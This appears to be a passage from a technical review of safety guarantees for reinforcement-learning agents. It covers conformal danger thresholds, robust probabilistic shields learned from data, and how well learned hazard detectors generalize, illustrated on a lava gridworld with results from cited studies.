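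Feldman and colleagues also trained versions of the system on images. One version monitored 200 simulated flights toward a gate and stopped 45. The average miss rate stayed within the target for all four image-compression methods they tried, as expected from the theory. However, simple statistical compression produced fewer false alarms than a neural network trained on the same small dataset. In the obstacle simulation, false alarms also fell when the drone's score took into account the distance to the nearest safe example.

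### How lucky was the calibration set?

The 10 percent guarantee is an average over the possible calibration sets as well as over new paths. A designer has only one calibration set, and it may have set the threshold too high. If no two scores tie, the chance of a seriously bad threshold is easy to calculate:

| Unsafe examples | Threshold | Average miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate is above 20% |
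|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | lowest score | 10% | 13% |
| 19 | second-lowest | 10% | 8% |
| 99 | tenth-lowest | 10% | 0.3% |

A designer may prefer to be 95 percent sure that this particular threshold misses at most 10 percent of unsafe paths. That takes at least 29 unsafe examples, with the threshold set at the lowest score among them. The threshold misses more than 10 percent only if none of the 29 falls in the lowest-scoring tenth of all unsafe paths, and the chance of that is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 percent.

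Learn-then-Test is a general method for guarantees of this stronger kind that treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) use it to choose recorded trajectories for training an agent. A model first learns a safety score from judgments about which of two short clips is safer. The researchers then label 200 randomly chosen trajectories as safe or unsafe, depending on whether their total cost exceeded a budget. They aim for 90 percent confidence that at most a quarter of the selected trajectories are unsafe.

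The test begins with the strictest threshold, which keeps the safest-looking 15 percent of the trajectories, including about 30 of the 200 labeled ones. If more than a quarter of the group were unsafe, the chance of finding four or fewer unsafe ones among 30 would be just under 10 percent, so the threshold passes if there are at most four. The procedure then tries looser thresholds in order, stops at the first one that fails and returns the last one that passed. Testing many thresholds doesn't add to the risk of error, because the procedure can return a bad threshold only if it first passes the earliest bad one on the list, and the chance of that is at most 10 percent.

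If the first threshold fails, the procedure issues no certificate. Haroon and Fleming tried it on 15 simulated tasks. It certified a selection on four and returned a cautious selection, marked as uncertified, on the other 11. Agents that imitated the selected trajectories stayed within the cost budget on 12 tasks, compared with two for agents that imitated all the data. In repeated tests with fresh samples of labels, the procedure wrongly issued a certificate at most 7.8 percent of the time in any setting.

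Even with this guarantee, fewer than 90 percent of the certificates issued may be right. For a simulated four-legged robot, the procedure issued a certificate in under 1 percent of the repetitions, and all of those certificates were wrong. The overall error rate was still tiny because certificates were so rare. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting a certificate together with how often the procedure would be expected to issue one.

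The certificate also covers the training data, not the trained agent. On a swimming task, only 14.5 percent of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the agent that imitated them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. The limit of one quarter is also lenient. With a limit of 5 percent, a sample of 30 trajectories would not pass even if all of them were safe, because a group that is 5 percent unsafe produces such a sample 21 percent of the time. No task in the experiments received a certificate at that level.

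### When new paths differ from the old ones

Exchangeability fails if the new grids differ from the calibration grids in a way that affects the scores of unsafe paths. Suppose a tenth of the new unsafe floors have a polish that the agent has never met, and it gives them all scores near 0. The agent misses all of these and 10 percent of the rest, so its miss rate rises to 19 percent. Feldman and colleagues give a general limit for such shifts:

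α + (N/(N + 1)) × (2d − d²),

where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new sources give to any one event. With N = 19 and d = 0.1, the limit is 28 percent. It is higher than 19 because it has to cover every possible shift of that size.

One experiment varied where the drone started. When all the calibration flights started in one half of the room, the miss rate rose well above the 5 percent target as more test flights started in the other half. When a quarter of the calibration flights started in that other half, the miss rate stayed near the target for every mix of test flights tried. A calibration set can therefore be adequate even if some kinds of failure are rare in it, as long as it includes them.

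The agent's own choices can cause a shift even if the world stays the same. Suppose the true miss rate is 10 percent, but a map has ten unsafe routes with independent scores. The chance that at least one of them passes is 65 percent, and a planner that looks for low scores will find it. The designers could instead take the lowest score of any unsafe route on each of 19 maps and use the second-lowest of these 19 scores as the threshold. The guarantee would then hold whichever route the planner picks, but the agent would reject more safe routes.

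Feldman and colleagues encountered a related problem when they used their alarm region to change how the drone flew. They tested two methods on 50 flights each, with a target miss rate of 10 percent. In the first, the planner treated the region as an obstacle, and the collision rate fell only from 52 to 32 percent. The drone took new routes and often hit the corners of obstacles, just outside the region. The second method left the original behavior alone until the planned route raised an alarm, then steered the drone toward an earlier safe flight. Its collision rate was 14 percent. The first alarm was still reliable because, until then, the drone behaved as it had during calibration.

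### Local and moving thresholds

An average guarantee can also hide a dangerously high miss rate in a minority of cases. If a fifth of the unsafe floors are polished, an agent that misses half of those and none of the others has an overall miss rate of 10 percent. Designers can set a separate threshold for each kind of floor, but they need at least nine unsafe examples of each kind. Without further assumptions, no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual situation from a finite amount of data, so designers have to settle for guarantees for groups of situations.

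Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, form the groups automatically. Their method, OCULAR, predicts a region that should contain a robot's next state 90 percent of the time. It uses part of the calibration data to train a decision tree that groups situations by the robot's speed, its action and the ground it sees ahead, and the rest to set a separate threshold for each group. Because the tree uses what the robot sees and not its position on a map, the thresholds also apply to new maps with similar-looking ground.

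OCULAR was tested on a simulated robot, using four maps with slippery areas that the robot's movement model ignored. With a single threshold, the regions contained the next state 100 percent of the time on normal ground but only 62 to 72 percent on slippery ground, even though the calibration data came from the test map. OCULAR used data only from the other three maps, and its regions contained the next state about 91 percent of the time on normal ground and 91 to 94 percent on slippery ground.

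The single threshold also made planning fail, because its regions on normal ground were 40 to 53 times as large as necessary and every route the planner considered seemed to end in a collision. On every map, the robot completed all 30 runs without a collision when it used OCULAR, and none when it used the single threshold. But the guarantee covers only one step at a time, and the planner chained the predictions together without a proof for the whole path. The guarantee also requires calibration data from similar ground, so a robot that has never driven on ice can't use OCULAR to estimate how uncertain its movements there will be.

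Online conformal methods adjust the threshold during use. For a 10 percent target, an agent could lower its threshold by 0.09 after each missed hazard and raise it by 0.01 after each hazard it catches. As long as the threshold stays within a fixed range, the increases and decreases must roughly cancel out over time, so the agent catches about nine hazards for every one it misses. Marques and Berenson point out that these methods need no calibration set, but that their guarantees hold only in the long run and don't adapt to the situation. On a lava grid, the agent discovers a missed hazard by falling into the lava, and it gets no feedback on the paths it rejects unless someone else tests the floor.

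## What can be guaranteed when movement probabilities are learned from data?

A calibrated threshold limits how often the agent accepts unsafe paths, averaged over many maps, but not the risk of any particular path. To limit that risk, the agent needs to know where its moves lead and how often they go wrong. If it has records of past moves, it can work out the highest path risk consistent with them. A shield, which restricts the agent in each state to actions judged safe enough, can then keep that risk within a limit.

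### Shields and the probabilities they assume

The first shields ruled out harm altogether, like the perfect filter described earlier. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) explains that these shields check one action at a time, replace any action that could lead to harm with a safe one, and never interfere with an agent that would have been perfectly safe without them.

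Probabilistic shields allow some risk. The version in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) compares each action with the safest one available. A parameter δ sets how close to the safest an action must be to be allowed, ranging from 0, which allows every action, to 1, which allows only the safest. In Heck and colleagues' formulation, δ = 0.5 allows up to twice the lowest achievable risk.

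This rule behaves oddly on the running grid. From the cell above the start, the agent can climb to the top row at no risk. Since twice zero is zero, the shield blocks the step toward the lava for any positive q. But if the agent started above the lava, the shield would let it walk along the edge, because each move has slightly less than twice the risk of climbing away. The rule does not limit the total risk. In one of the tests by Heck and colleagues, a variant of this shield left a power-management agent's behavior unchanged, with a 48 percent risk, when the limit was 1 percent.

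*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents a shield that limits the total risk during and after training. It works only if the designers know every transition probability that matters for safety. On the running grid, someone would have to give the agent the value of q.

### From counts to intervals

An interval MDP replaces each unknown transition probability with a range. It is a simple kind of robust MDP, a model that contains a set of possible transition probabilities instead of one estimate. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to interval Markov chains in formal verification and bounded-parameter MDPs in AI.

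To build one from data, the designers count how often each action in each state led to each next state. They put a confidence interval around each observed frequency and divide the permitted chance of error among the intervals, so that there is, say, a 95 percent probability that every interval contains the true probability.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do this for an agent that has a fixed set of records and can't collect more. Each of their intervals extends on both sides of the estimate by

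√(ln(2/δ_T) / (2N)),

where N is the number of times the records contain that action in that state, and δ_T is the interval's share of the permitted error. The formula is simple, but it is wasteful when slips are rare. After 20 clean exits, a one-sided version at 95 percent confidence puts the upper bound on q at 0.274. The exact calculation, called a Clopper-Pearson bound, gives the 0.139 found earlier. The difference grows with more data. To bring the bound on the short path's risk down to 0.2, the agent would need 292 clean exits with the simple formula and 41 with the exact one.

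For the running grid, suppose that all three cells above the lava share one slip rate, somewhere between 0 and 0.139.

### The safest action against the worst probabilities

Suilen and colleagues describe a robust MDP as a game. The agent picks an action, and an imagined adversary then picks the transition probabilities, from within the intervals, that hurt the agent most. Let β(s) be the lowest worst-case risk that the agent can achieve from state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe. For every other state, the robust Bellman recursion gives

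β(s) = min over a of [ max over P in the intervals of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × β(s′) ].

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. A program can start with 1 for lava and 0 for every other cell, then recalculate all the cells until the numbers stop changing.

On the open running grid this takes very little work. In the first pass, any exit from a cell above the lava, other than straight down, has a worst-case risk of 0.139 × 1 + 0.861 × 0 = 0.139. In the second pass, moving from one such cell to the next has become more expensive, at 0.139 + 0.861 × 0.139 = 0.259, because the agent has to get away from the next cell too. Climbing to the top row still has a risk of 0.139, so that remains the minimum. From every other free cell, the agent can reach the goal without passing above the lava. The final values are:

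```
top row       0     0       0       0       0
middle row    0     0.139   0.139   0.139   0
bottom row    0     1       1       1       0
```

The adversary's choice is less obvious when an action has several outcomes, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose a move could end in lava (probability 0 to 0.2), in a cell with β = 0.139 (0.1 to 0.5) or in a safe cell (0.4 to 0.9). The adversary first gives each outcome its minimum, which uses up 0.5. It then assigns the remaining 0.5 to the most dangerous outcomes first, so lava gets its full 0.2 and the cell with β = 0.139 rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The worst-case risk is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.139 = 0.256.

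*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this robust reading of the intervals with an optimistic one. If the data put an action's risk between 10 and 30 percent and the limit is 20 percent, a robust shield uses the 30 percent and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the 10 percent and allows it. The optimistic reading helps an agent explore but provides no guarantee.

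### Two shields with the same tolerance

Let the tolerance be 0.3, and suppose for now that the agent makes no random choices. A memoryless shield bases its decision only on the current cell. It allows an action if the worst-case risk of taking it, and then continuing as safely as possible, is within the tolerance. Galesloot et al. and Brorholt et al. use shields of this type, which ignore the risk the agent has already taken so that they are easier to compute. If no action qualifies, their shields allow the actions closest in risk to the safest one.

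The alternative is to keep a budget. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the 2025 shield in this way to robust MDPs. The agent starts with a budget y equal to the tolerance. With each action it also chooses a budget v(s′) for every state s′ where it might end up, and the shield allows the action only if

max over P in the intervals of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′) ≤ y.

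Each budget v(s′) must be at least β(s′), so lava always counts as 1. T-UCT, the planner discussed earlier, updates its budget in much the same way but uses its own estimates instead of the worst probabilities in an interval.

The two shields treat the short path differently:

| Move | Worst-case risk if the agent then plays safe | Memoryless shield | Budget before the move | Budget shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
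| Up from the start | 0 | allows | 0.3 | allows |
| Right, to the first cell above lava | 0.139 | allows | 0.3 | allows |
| Right, to the second | 0.259 | allows | 0.3 | allows |
| Right, to the third | 0.259 | allows | 0.187 | blocks |
| Right, to the cell above the goal | 0.139 | allows | – | – |
| Down to the goal | 0 | allows | – | – |

The memoryless shield allows the whole short path, whose worst-case risk is 1 − 0.861³ = 0.362. The shield evaluates each move on the assumption that the agent will act safely afterwards, which the agent never does, so every move passes.

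On a longer map the excess would be much larger. Past 20 lava cells in a row, each move would still pass at 0.259, but the worst-case risk of the whole path would be 95 percent. The shield would also let the agent pace back and forth above the lava until it slipped, a realistic worry while the agent is still exploring. All this is consistent with the theorem that Galesloot and colleagues prove, which guarantees, with high confidence, that after each allowed action the agent *could* keep its remaining risk within the tolerance.

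With the budget shield, the first exit uses up part of the 0.3 budget. The agent must satisfy 0.139 × 1 + 0.861 × v ≤ 0.3, so v, its budget in the second cell, is at most 0.187. Another move along the lava would need 0.259. Climbing needs only 0.139, so the agent has to go up. It then has about 0.056 left, too little to come back down to the edge. Its total worst-case risk is 1 − 0.861² = 0.259.

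This compromise is useless on the running example's grid. Any route through the top row takes 8 moves, so the agent accepts two exposures and arrives no sooner than it would by taking the detour. An agent that maximizes reward under this shield would take the detour from the start.

The actual shield also permits random choices, so the agent can use the whole budget. It could take the short path on 83 percent of trips and the detour on the rest, for a worst-case risk of 0.83 × 0.362 = 0.3. As with T-UCT, the limit then applies to the policy as a whole, and the agent may still follow a path whose own risk exceeds it.

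A memoryless shield can also fail because it doesn't look far enough ahead. In one test by Brorholt and colleagues, the agent chose between two roads and followed its choice for 100 steps. One road was safe, and the other gave a higher reward but had a chance of slipping at every step. The shield's limit was 5 percent. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the trained agent had an unsafe trip 40 percent of the time, and with 100 steps it never did.

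### Why the agent has to divide its budget in advance

A record of the agent's past isn't enough to make a shield both safe and fully permissive. Heck and colleagues prove this with a small example in which the agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. In either room it can leave safely or take an action that certainly leads to harm, and the overall probability of harm must not exceed 0.5.

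A policy that takes the harmful action in only one room has a risk of 0.5, so it is within the limit. But when the agent proposes the harmful action in the left room, its history doesn't show what it would have done in the right one. If the shield allows the action in both rooms, the risk can reach 1. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a safe policy. Heck and colleagues show that the same problem can arise for any limit between 0 and 1.

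The impossibility result applies only to shields that receive just the agent's history and its proposed choice of action. The budget shield avoids it by also requiring the agent to divide its budget before chance picks the room, for instance 1 for the left room and 0 for the right. The shield then enforces that division.

Memory still helps a shield that can't require such a commitment. One of the test environments that Heck and colleagues use is a slippery 5 × 3 corridor with a pit, which is about the size of the running grid. An agent trained only for reward fell into the pit 12.5 percent of the time without a shield. Heck and colleagues then compared shields that keep the total risk within a limit, with the true probabilities known:

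| Limit | Actions allowed, memoryless | Actions allowed, with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 97% |

Unlike the shield in the previous example, these memoryless shields guarantee that the total risk stays within the limit, by banning more actions outright. At a limit of 0.1, the memoryless shield allowed no more than a shield that accepts no risk. At 0.2, the agent was already within the limit, so an ideal shield would have blocked nothing.

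### How many clean exits make the short path acceptable?

More data narrows the intervals, so the shield can allow more actions. After N exits without a slip, the upper bound on q is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), so the worst-case risk of the short path is 1 − 0.05^(3/N). The budget shield allows the whole path once this risk falls to the tolerance. The memoryless shield only requires the risk from two exposures to be within the tolerance, so it allows the path sooner, while the worst-case risk of the whole path is still above the tolerance.

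| Tolerance | Clean exits needed, budget shield | Clean exits needed, memoryless shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 41 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 86 | 57 |

At a tolerance of 0.2, one recorded slip raises the number of exits the budget shield needs from 41 to 65. Even on a good floor with q = 0.02, the chance of 41 exits in a row without a slip is only 44 percent. As before, an agent that rechecks the bound after every exit would need a stricter bound.

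These numbers are optimistic because they pool the data from all three cells. The usual method gives each combination of state and action its own intervals and lets the adversary choose the worst probabilities separately for each combination. Such a model is called rectangular. On the running grid, nine combinations have an uncertain outcome (three cells and three directions, since moving down always ends in lava). Each has two possible outcomes, slipping or not, so the 5 percent chance of error is split among 18 intervals. With the two-sided intervals that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, the short path becomes acceptable at a tolerance of 0.2 after 89 clean exits for each of its three exposed moves, or 267 in total.

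Pooling is easy here because one number describes the whole floor and a higher q is always worse. In general, when a model links the probabilities in different states, finding the best robust policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. Rectangular models avoid this difficulty, but they can exaggerate the danger, as in the earlier example of two theories, each with a different slippery cell.

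### What the robust shielding study proved

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove two main properties of their budget shield, soundness and optimality. Soundness means that every policy the shield admits keeps the risk within the limit, whatever probabilities the adversary picks from the intervals. Optimality means that for every policy that is safe in this worst-case sense, the shield admits one that earns at least as much reward, apart from a small error.

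The first of their four theorems covers soundness and also guarantees that the agent can't get stuck. Whatever the agent has done so far under the shield, it always has a way to continue within its budget. The second covers optimality, up to an error that disappears if the program computes β exactly.

The other two theorems connect the learned model to the real environment. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows is safe in the real environment. As the intervals narrow, the best return possible under the shield approaches the best return of any policy that is safe there, provided that some policy is safer than the limit requires.

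The optimality guarantee is therefore weaker when data are scarce. Suppose the agent has 20 clean exits and a tolerance of 0.3, and the true value of q is 0.02. The short path has a true risk of 0.059, but the shield can't admit it as a fixed choice because its worst-case risk is 0.362. The fourth theorem bounds this lost return. For undiscounted rewards, however, the bound depends on how long an episode might last, and the paper's general estimate of that length grows exponentially with the number of states. The bound shows that the loss vanishes as data accumulate, but it is little help in deciding how much data to collect.

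### Point estimates against robust shields

The experiments used three environments, each in two variants:

| Environment | The agent's task | Violation | Highest allowed chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | keep a data buffer from running empty | using the fast mode more than 50 times in 100 steps | 50% |
| Media Streaming, variant | the same | letting a danger level, which the fast mode tends to raise, exceed 20 | 50% |
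| Color Bomb Gridworld | reach colored goals on a 15 × 15 grid | entering a bomb cell | 50% |
| Color Bomb Gridworld, variant | the same | entering a bomb cell and not getting to a medic cell within 10 steps, or not staying there for one more | 1% |
| Pacman | collect coins in a maze | meeting the ghost | 5% |
| Slippery Pacman | the same, but 10 percent of moves go astray | meeting the ghost | 50% |

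The Color Bomb Gridworld is the closest to the grid in our running example. Outside the medic cells, the agent's chosen action fails 10 percent of the time and one of the other four actions happens instead.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields. One used the true probabilities, and another treated the observed frequencies as the true ones. The other two were robust. One was given the possible transitions, and the other had to learn them along with their probabilities. The three learned shields used between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair, and the robust ones had an overall confidence level of 95 percent.

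The point-estimate shield often broke the safety requirement at small and moderate sample sizes, even though the agent earned high rewards, for example in Pacman.

The robust shields met the requirement wherever the program could build them. In Slippery Pacman, it couldn't build one from the smallest samples because the intervals were so wide that no policy was safe in the worst case. With somewhat more data, the agents stayed well within the limit but earned less reward than they could have. As the samples grew, their rewards came close to those of the agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

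In these tests, four of the six limits allowed a violation half the time, which would be far too lenient for lava. The tests also used only 15 evaluation episodes in each of three runs. Even if all 45 episodes were safe, that would be consistent with a violation rate of 6 percent, so the experiments can expose a badly unsafe shield but can't confirm that a shield meets a limit of 1 or 5 percent. The case for the robust shields at those limits depends on the proofs.

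The trained agents also had less freedom than the optimality theorem allows. The program added the same margin to the lowest achievable risk of every next state instead of searching over all ways to divide the budget. In the two-room example, this would give each room a budget of 0.5, so the agent couldn't reserve the whole budget for one room, although the theory permits it.

Galesloot and colleagues provide further evidence that shields help when data are scarce, using the memoryless version. In Frozen Lake, an 8 × 8 grid with holes, neither shielded nor unshielded agents reached the goal when trained on small datasets, but the shielded agents learned to avoid the holes, while the unshielded ones sometimes chose unsafe actions. In a Pacman maze with two ghosts, the worst 1 percent of 1,000 shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

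### What the guarantee rests on

The guarantee contains two probabilities. On the running grid, the intervals are right with at least 95 percent probability, and if they are right, the chance that a trip ends in lava is at most 0.3. Before anyone collects the data, the overall chance is therefore at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.335. But if the intervals are wrong, they are wrong on every trip, and starting each one with a new budget doesn't help.

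Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sampled every action in every state of a simulator, where mistakes are harmless. The Color Bomb Gridworld has 225 cells and five actions, so sampling each action 20,000 times in each cell would take 22.5 million samples. On a real floor, an agent risks a slip each time it collects data on an exit from a cell above the lava. If q is 0.10, it has a 1.3 percent chance of completing 41 exits without slipping. A simulator avoids this danger, but the guarantee applies to the real floor only if the simulator's slip rate matches the real one.

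An agent that learns from existing records faces a milder version of the problem. When the records contain few examples of an action, the intervals for its movement probabilities are wide and a robust shield blocks the action. This protects the agent, but it may rule out the only good route because nobody has tried it.

The designers also need to know which transitions are possible. Galesloot et al. and Brorholt et al. both assume this knowledge. In the running grid example, the designers must know that moves along the top row can't end in lava, which observing clean moves alone can't prove.

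One of the two robust shields in the 2026 study by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replaces this knowledge with an assumed minimum probability for every possible transition. If that minimum is, say, 1 percent, an outcome that never occurs in enough trials is probably impossible. By the paper's method, the agent on the running grid would need 1,044 trials of a top-row move, all with the same outcome, before it could rule out all others. If a slip had a 0.5 percent chance, the assumption would be false, and the shield might treat a real danger as impossible.

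Narrow intervals do not protect against a mislabeled map. The recursion starts by assigning a risk of 1 to the unsafe cells, so if the map labels a lava cell as ordinary floor, the shield will calculate the risk of entering it as if it were floor. Better estimates of where the agent's moves lead would make the probability of reaching that cell more precise, but would not correct the risk assigned to it.

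Finally, the data must describe the floor that the agent will cross. The robust shield tolerates some change, because the adversary can pick different probabilities at each step. If q varies during the trip but stays below 0.139, the guarantee still holds. If somebody polishes the floor after the agent has collected its data and q rises to 0.20, the shield will still calculate a risk of 0.259 for two exposures, but the true risk will be 0.36. The agent would have to notice the change and widen its intervals, but it can't detect the change from the old records alone.

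## Do learned danger detectors work on grids the agent has never seen?

An agent has no records for the cells of a new grid, so it can't count slips there. But if lava is still deadly and the moves still work the same way, a neural network trained on other layouts may recognize the danger. Tests since 2019 suggest that it often will, but not reliably enough to rule out accidents. In this section, moves on the running grid are certain (q = 0) unless stated otherwise, so the errors come from how the network generalizes.

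Suppose an agent has trained on many grids, all with lava in the bottom row. The rules "don't move onto lava" and "don't move down from the middle row" fit this experience equally well. If the next grid has lava in the middle row, only the first rule protects the agent. Training on more varied layouts eliminates more wrong rules, but it's hard to know in advance how many layouts are enough.

### One lava cell and a thousand training grids

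In *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) varied the number of training grids from 1 to 1,000. Each 5 × 5 grid had walls, one lava cell and one goal. The agent scored 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering lava and 0 if it did neither within 50 steps. The test grids came from the same distribution as the training grids, and the agent could not learn during testing.

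In the Full setting, the agent saw the whole map. In the Reveal setting, it saw only part of the map at first and uncovered the rest through a 3 × 3 window as it moved.

The basic agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return from each available action. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Kenton and colleagues compared it with several modified versions:

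- An ensemble of nine DQNs picked the action with the highest average estimate. Another version used a majority vote.
- One DQN used dropout during training.
- A DQN with a "blocker" used a second network to predict the probability that an action would lead to catastrophe. If this exceeded 50 percent, the blocker rejected the action and checked the agent's next choice. If it rejected every action, the episode ended.
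- The last version combined the blocker with the ensemble.

The blocker learned from the DQN's own accidents. During training, the program stored each state and action, along with whether a catastrophe occurred.

The ensemble averaged the estimates of its nine networks, which reduced the effect of individual mistakes, but it didn't reject actions when the networks disagreed. For example, in one unseen Full grid, one network gave its highest estimate to a move into lava, but a different move had the highest average. If eight networks value a fatal move at −1 and the ninth values it at 0.9, the average is −0.79. Averaging doesn't help when most of the networks make the same mistake.

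The plain DQN still entered lava on new grids after performing almost perfectly on 1,000 training grids. Most of the modifications reduced these catastrophes, even with very few training grids, but none eliminated them. For the Reveal setting, the published charts mark catastrophe rates from 0 to 9 percent and the share of solved test grids from 25 to 75 percent.

Agents solved more new grids in the Full setting, where they could see the whole map, than in Reveal, but their catastrophe rates were similar. Hidden lava therefore can't be the main explanation for the accidents.

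Training on more grids does help. Kenton and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 10,000 similar grids were enough for perfect generalization. In *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained on a wide range of mazes solved nearly all of 1,000 randomly sampled ones. Those mazes had no lava, though, so the result doesn't show how an agent would fail in a hazardous grid.

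### Why the blocker may have been too cautious

With more than 100 training grids, the DQN with a blocker had fewer catastrophes than the plain DQN but solved fewer test grids. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the blocker raised too many false alarms.

A single false alarm can make a grid unsolvable. In the Full setting, the agent sees the same picture each time it returns to a cell, so the blocker rejects the same move every time. On the walled running grid, the only route to the goal takes six moves, and a false alarm on any of them blocks it. If each move independently had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the route would be blocked on 26 percent of such grids. With few training grids, false alarms may have mattered less because the plain DQN solved fewer new grids anyway.

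Kenton and colleagues treated running out of time as an acceptable failure and entering lava as an unacceptable one, so by their standard the blocker could still be worth using. They fixed its threshold at 50 percent. Because the training and test grids came from the same source, they could instead have used conformal calibration on a separate set of grids to choose a threshold that limits missed hazards.

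### When the fatal move comes several steps earlier

The blocker flags an action as dangerous only just before the catastrophe. This is enough on the running grid if q = 0, but if q = 1, the cells above the lava are irrecoverable. A classifier trained on immediate outcomes would label the step onto the first of these cells as safe, and would then have to block every move from there.

The same problem arises in CoinRun, a platform game with many computer-generated levels. An agent that jumps can land in lava about five steps later, and it can't change course in midair. OATML (2019), the authors' research group at Oxford, describes a test in which averaging the decisions of an ensemble of five agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes on new levels.

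The researchers suspect that averaging made the agent's behavior inconsistent over time. It might lead the agent to plan an early jump at one step and a late jump at the next. Either plan might succeed if the agent followed it throughout, but switching between them could land the agent in lava. On the 5 × 5 grids, the agent has no momentum, so changing plans is less dangerous.

The ensemble was still useful for predicting accidents. OATML's post describes a danger score that combined the mean and standard deviation of the five agents' value estimates, with the standard deviation measuring how much the agents disagreed. The researchers used ROC curves to test, on 1,000 unseen levels, how well the score predicted a catastrophe within one step or within ten.

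Including disagreement improved the predictions when the agents had trained on 10 levels and the window was one step. It helped less when the window was ten steps or the agents had trained on 200 levels. Predictions were also much better at one step than at ten, but a warning one step before landing comes too late because the agent is already in the air.

Detectors can learn to predict delayed danger if their training labels cover it. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) predicts a probability for each possible number of steps until the agent reaches an unsafe state, and the probability that it stays safe throughout the period considered. This distinguishes a small chance of lava on the next step from a large chance of lava ten steps later, which a single danger score could confuse.

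*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) tested this kind of predictor on driving data from a different source, without further training. Performance generally fell, but the predictor improved generalization in several cases. When tested on the less diverse dataset, agents trained on the more diverse one left the road less often than agents trained on the less diverse one. Variety in the training data may therefore have helped more than similarity to the test data.

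### A detector trained on one grid

In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) trained a detector on one 10 × 10 grid and used it on three new 15 × 15 grids. The hazard was an obstacle that moved up and down. The detector learned to flag states from which careless actions could cause a collision within two steps.

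On the new grids, the agent learned its route by trial and error. Whenever the detector flagged a state, the agent switched to a handwritten safe policy, which made it wait if the obstacle was approaching or move aside if it was already in the obstacle's path. The table gives the share of training episodes that ended in a collision for each of two learning algorithms.

| New grid | Q-learning alone | Q-learning with detector | SARSA alone | SARSA with detector |
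|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 2.7% |

On all three grids, the agent also reached the goal more often with the detector. Part of the improvement came from the safe policy, which could use a "do nothing" action that the ordinary agent didn't have.

The detector probably transferred well because its inputs, the distance to the obstacle and the directions of the agent and the obstacle, mean the same thing on every grid. The DQNs in the 2019 experiment had to work out such relationships from pixels. A designer who can supply the right measurements avoids much of the generalization problem, but only for hazards they have anticipated.

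*Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) studies a setting closer to the lava problem. Its agent learned to distinguish safe from unsafe observations on one map, then used what it had learned on harder lava maps. It visited unsafe states much less often than agents with no safety mechanism. An older method was even safer, but on one map its agent stayed in a small safe region and never reached the goal. The comparison used only three random seeds.

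### Dangerous places and dangerous moves

A detector can score well on new layouts without learning which move to avoid. On the running example's grid, the agent can be in 11 cells before it reaches the goal, and it has four possible moves in each. Four of these 44 combinations lead into lava: moving right from the start cell, and moving down from each of the three cells above the lava.

Suppose a detector gives the same high score to all four moves from any cell next to lava. It will flag all 4 fatal moves and 12 of the 40 safe ones. The area under its ROC curve is (28 + 12/2)/40 = 0.85, which looks good. But the agent can't use it to identify which of the four moves from a cell is fatal.

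Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, found nearly the same pattern in simulated robot arms. The robot's policy proposed 16 short movements, and learned critics predicted whether each would break a safety rule, for example by pushing the wrong object. On layouts held out from training, the critics that saw the proposed movement had areas of 0.778 to 0.864, and a critic that saw only the current state also reached 0.864.

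When Bolla compared the 16 movements proposed in the same state, the area fell to between 0.551 and 0.560, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the policy's first proposal was unsafe but some others were safe, the best critic picked a safe one 56 percent of the time, versus 39 percent by chance.

These critics had little opportunity to learn to tell safe movements from unsafe ones, because only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions included both. A lava detector may do better, partly because four moves on a grid differ more clearly than 16 similar movements of a robot arm. Still, a blocker that rejects one move and then checks the next needs to distinguish between moves from the same cell, and a detector can fail at this yet score well on the usual area under the curve.

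Moving only the hazard is a more direct test. Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of maze scenes in which the ball, its speed and the proposed action were the same, but a block was in a different place, making the action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. A filter that used the planner's compressed description of the image was never right about both scenes in a pair. Adding safety labels to the planner's training raised this to 10 percent of pairs, while a separate description trained only on safety labels reached 86 percent. All of the block's possible positions were represented in training, so even the best result doesn't establish that the filter would work on a new maze.

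### Rejecting impossible plans on new lava grids

Some agents plan by choosing intermediate targets, such as a cell on the way to the goal. On an unfamiliar grid, the network that proposes targets may generate one that the agent can't reach. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) added a second network that learns to reject unreachable targets.
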